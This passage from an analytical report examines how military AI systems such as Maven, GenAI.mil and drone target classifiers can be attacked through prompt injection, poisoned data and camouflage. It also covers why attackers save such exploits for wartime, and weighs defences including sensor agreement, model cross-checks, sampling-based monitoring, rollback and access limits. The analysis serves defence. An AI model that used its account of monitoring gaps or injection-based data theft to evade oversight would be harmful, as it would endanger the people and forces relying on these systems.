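Dependence on one model has already caused trouble for the Pentagon, though through a contract dispute rather than an attack. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the model's use. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told staff to remove its products from all national security systems, an action a federal judge later ruled illegal. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily turn on other models in classified systems.

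Russia may have a similar dependence. TechRadar reports that a Ukrainian adviser believes a second Russian drone, the Molniya, carries the same onboard setup as the V2U, and that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. There is no independent confirmation of this. If the two drones share a model, one camouflage pattern might work against both.

Sharing a model also helps the defender. The supplier can protect every user with one update, provided that someone has found the weakness and every system can receive the update.

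### Repairs after fielding

Noma reported the Gemini flaw to Google in May 2025, and Google finished fixing it late that year, according to SecurityWeek. Google had to separate two of its products and change how they retrieve and index information, all on servers it controlled. A similar flaw in a classified system could take longer to fix, because the military would also have to test and approve the new version on its own network.

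Replacing a model is also slow. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and the Pentagon launched it on 31 August. Later updates should be quicker because the supplier and the Pentagon have already built the environment. An unfamiliar model from another company, however, might need much of that work again.

After retraining a classifier, engineers also have to check that it still recognises everything else. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for one setting can make a model worse in others. A classifier retrained after an attack in Europe might therefore need new tests in deserts and the tropics.

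Some drones have weaknesses that software cannot fix. A drone with only an ordinary camera, for example, needs a new sensor to detect heat. At a hypothetical price of $300 per sensor, fitting 100,000 drones would cost $30 million before labour, and the extra weight could shorten their range. Designers who include the sensor from the start avoid a recall and can plan for the weight. No public figure shows what it costs to repair a fielded military model, so the added cost of acting late is unknown.

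### Attacks saved for a war

An enemy who finds a weakness has a reason to keep it secret, because using it may show the defender what to fix. He can also prepare without being noticed. MITRE, a research organization that catalogues attacks on AI, lists training a stand-in model and crafting deceptive data as ways attackers prepare, and notes that some of this work can be done offline.

An attacker who holds an attack in reserve risks having an update spoil it. If each monthly update has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the attack has only about a 28 percent chance of still working after a year. Attackers would do better to reserve attacks that exploit things that change slowly, such as a drone's sensors or language models' basic difficulty in telling instructions from data. Frequent updates give the defender some protection, but only if they change the weakness the attacker has found.

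An attack meant to hide launchers or corrupt target lists is worth most on the first day of a war, so an attacker has reason to save it until then. A year without such attacks is therefore weak evidence that Maven or a drone can resist them. Spies have less reason to wait, since stolen information is useful in peacetime. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal data and gain access to networks.

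### Protecting systems already in service

**Independent sensors** are probably the best protection against painted patterns, but requiring them to agree makes the system miss more real targets. If a camera and a heat sensor each accept 20 percent of decoys and their errors are unrelated, only 4 percent of decoys fool both. If each sensor detects 90 percent of real targets, though, the two agree on only 81 percent. Requiring agreement also helps less when the enemy puts a heater in the decoy. For Maven, the second source has to reach the reviewer by a separate route, since an intruder who controls the shared display could falsify both.

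**Different models** can also check each other. GenAI.mil now offers three, but users choose one by task, and the Pentagon has not described any routine comparison between them. Attacks often work on more than one language model, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two kinds of sensor. Running a job on two models of similar size also takes about twice the computing power. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon already lacked capacity and needed to match models to tasks more carefully. It would make more sense to reserve double-checking for decisions with serious consequences.

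**Monitoring in use** could show when a system starts to miss things, but only if someone checks what the AI left unmarked. Suppose 20 of 10,000 unmarked images contain a hidden launcher. An analyst who checks 100 at random has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20, and would still have to recognise the launcher. Checking 1,000 raises the chance to about 88 percent, but takes nearly 17 hours at a minute per image.

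Defenders can see an attack and still be too slow to stop it. In a simulation involving the Virginia National Guard, organizers left an AI attacker's traffic unencrypted so the human defenders could watch it. The defenders still lost badly, according to a Guard member quoted by Marine Corps Times. The exercise involved AI used for hacking, not attacks on AI, but a monitor for GenAI.mil would face the same speed problem.

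**Quickly returning to an earlier version** works well if an update introduced the weakness, for example through poisoned training data. It doesn't help if both versions have the same flaw, and it can't recover a leaked file. False information may also remain in a database or an agent's memory after the model is replaced. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes tracing such information to its source and resetting the affected agents, but applies the idea only to a hypothetical scenario.

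The Pentagon would have to keep the earlier version tested and ready to run. Returning to manual work could be even harder, because a cell of 20 people cannot do by hand what once took 2,000. Units could practise this with fewer targets, but it would take up training time.

**Incident logs** help investigators separate attacks from ordinary errors. A useful log records the input, the model's version, its answer, what the operator decided and what turned out to be true. The last item is the hardest to get, because a drone usually destroys itself and jamming may stop it from sending its final pictures. Maven's users can watch a strike's effects, but if they rely on the same false feed, the log will record a success. Logs also take storage and staff, and an enemy who stole them would learn which attacks had worked.

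**Limits on use** are the most practical protection for language models because they reduce the harm even when an attack succeeds. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that organizations should restrict what data an assistant can reach. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users set such restrictions. In the Gemini case, blocking requests to outside image servers would probably have kept the stolen data from leaving by that route.

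Restricting a system makes it less useful. An agent that can read one folder is safer than one that can read every folder, but it will answer fewer questions. Commanders using Maven could require a separate source before striking a target near civilians, but some real targets would escape while they waited. A drone is harder to restrict, because if it needs a pilot's permission for the final dive, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, which is the problem its AI was meant to solve. Before launch, its operators could instead limit where and when it may attack.
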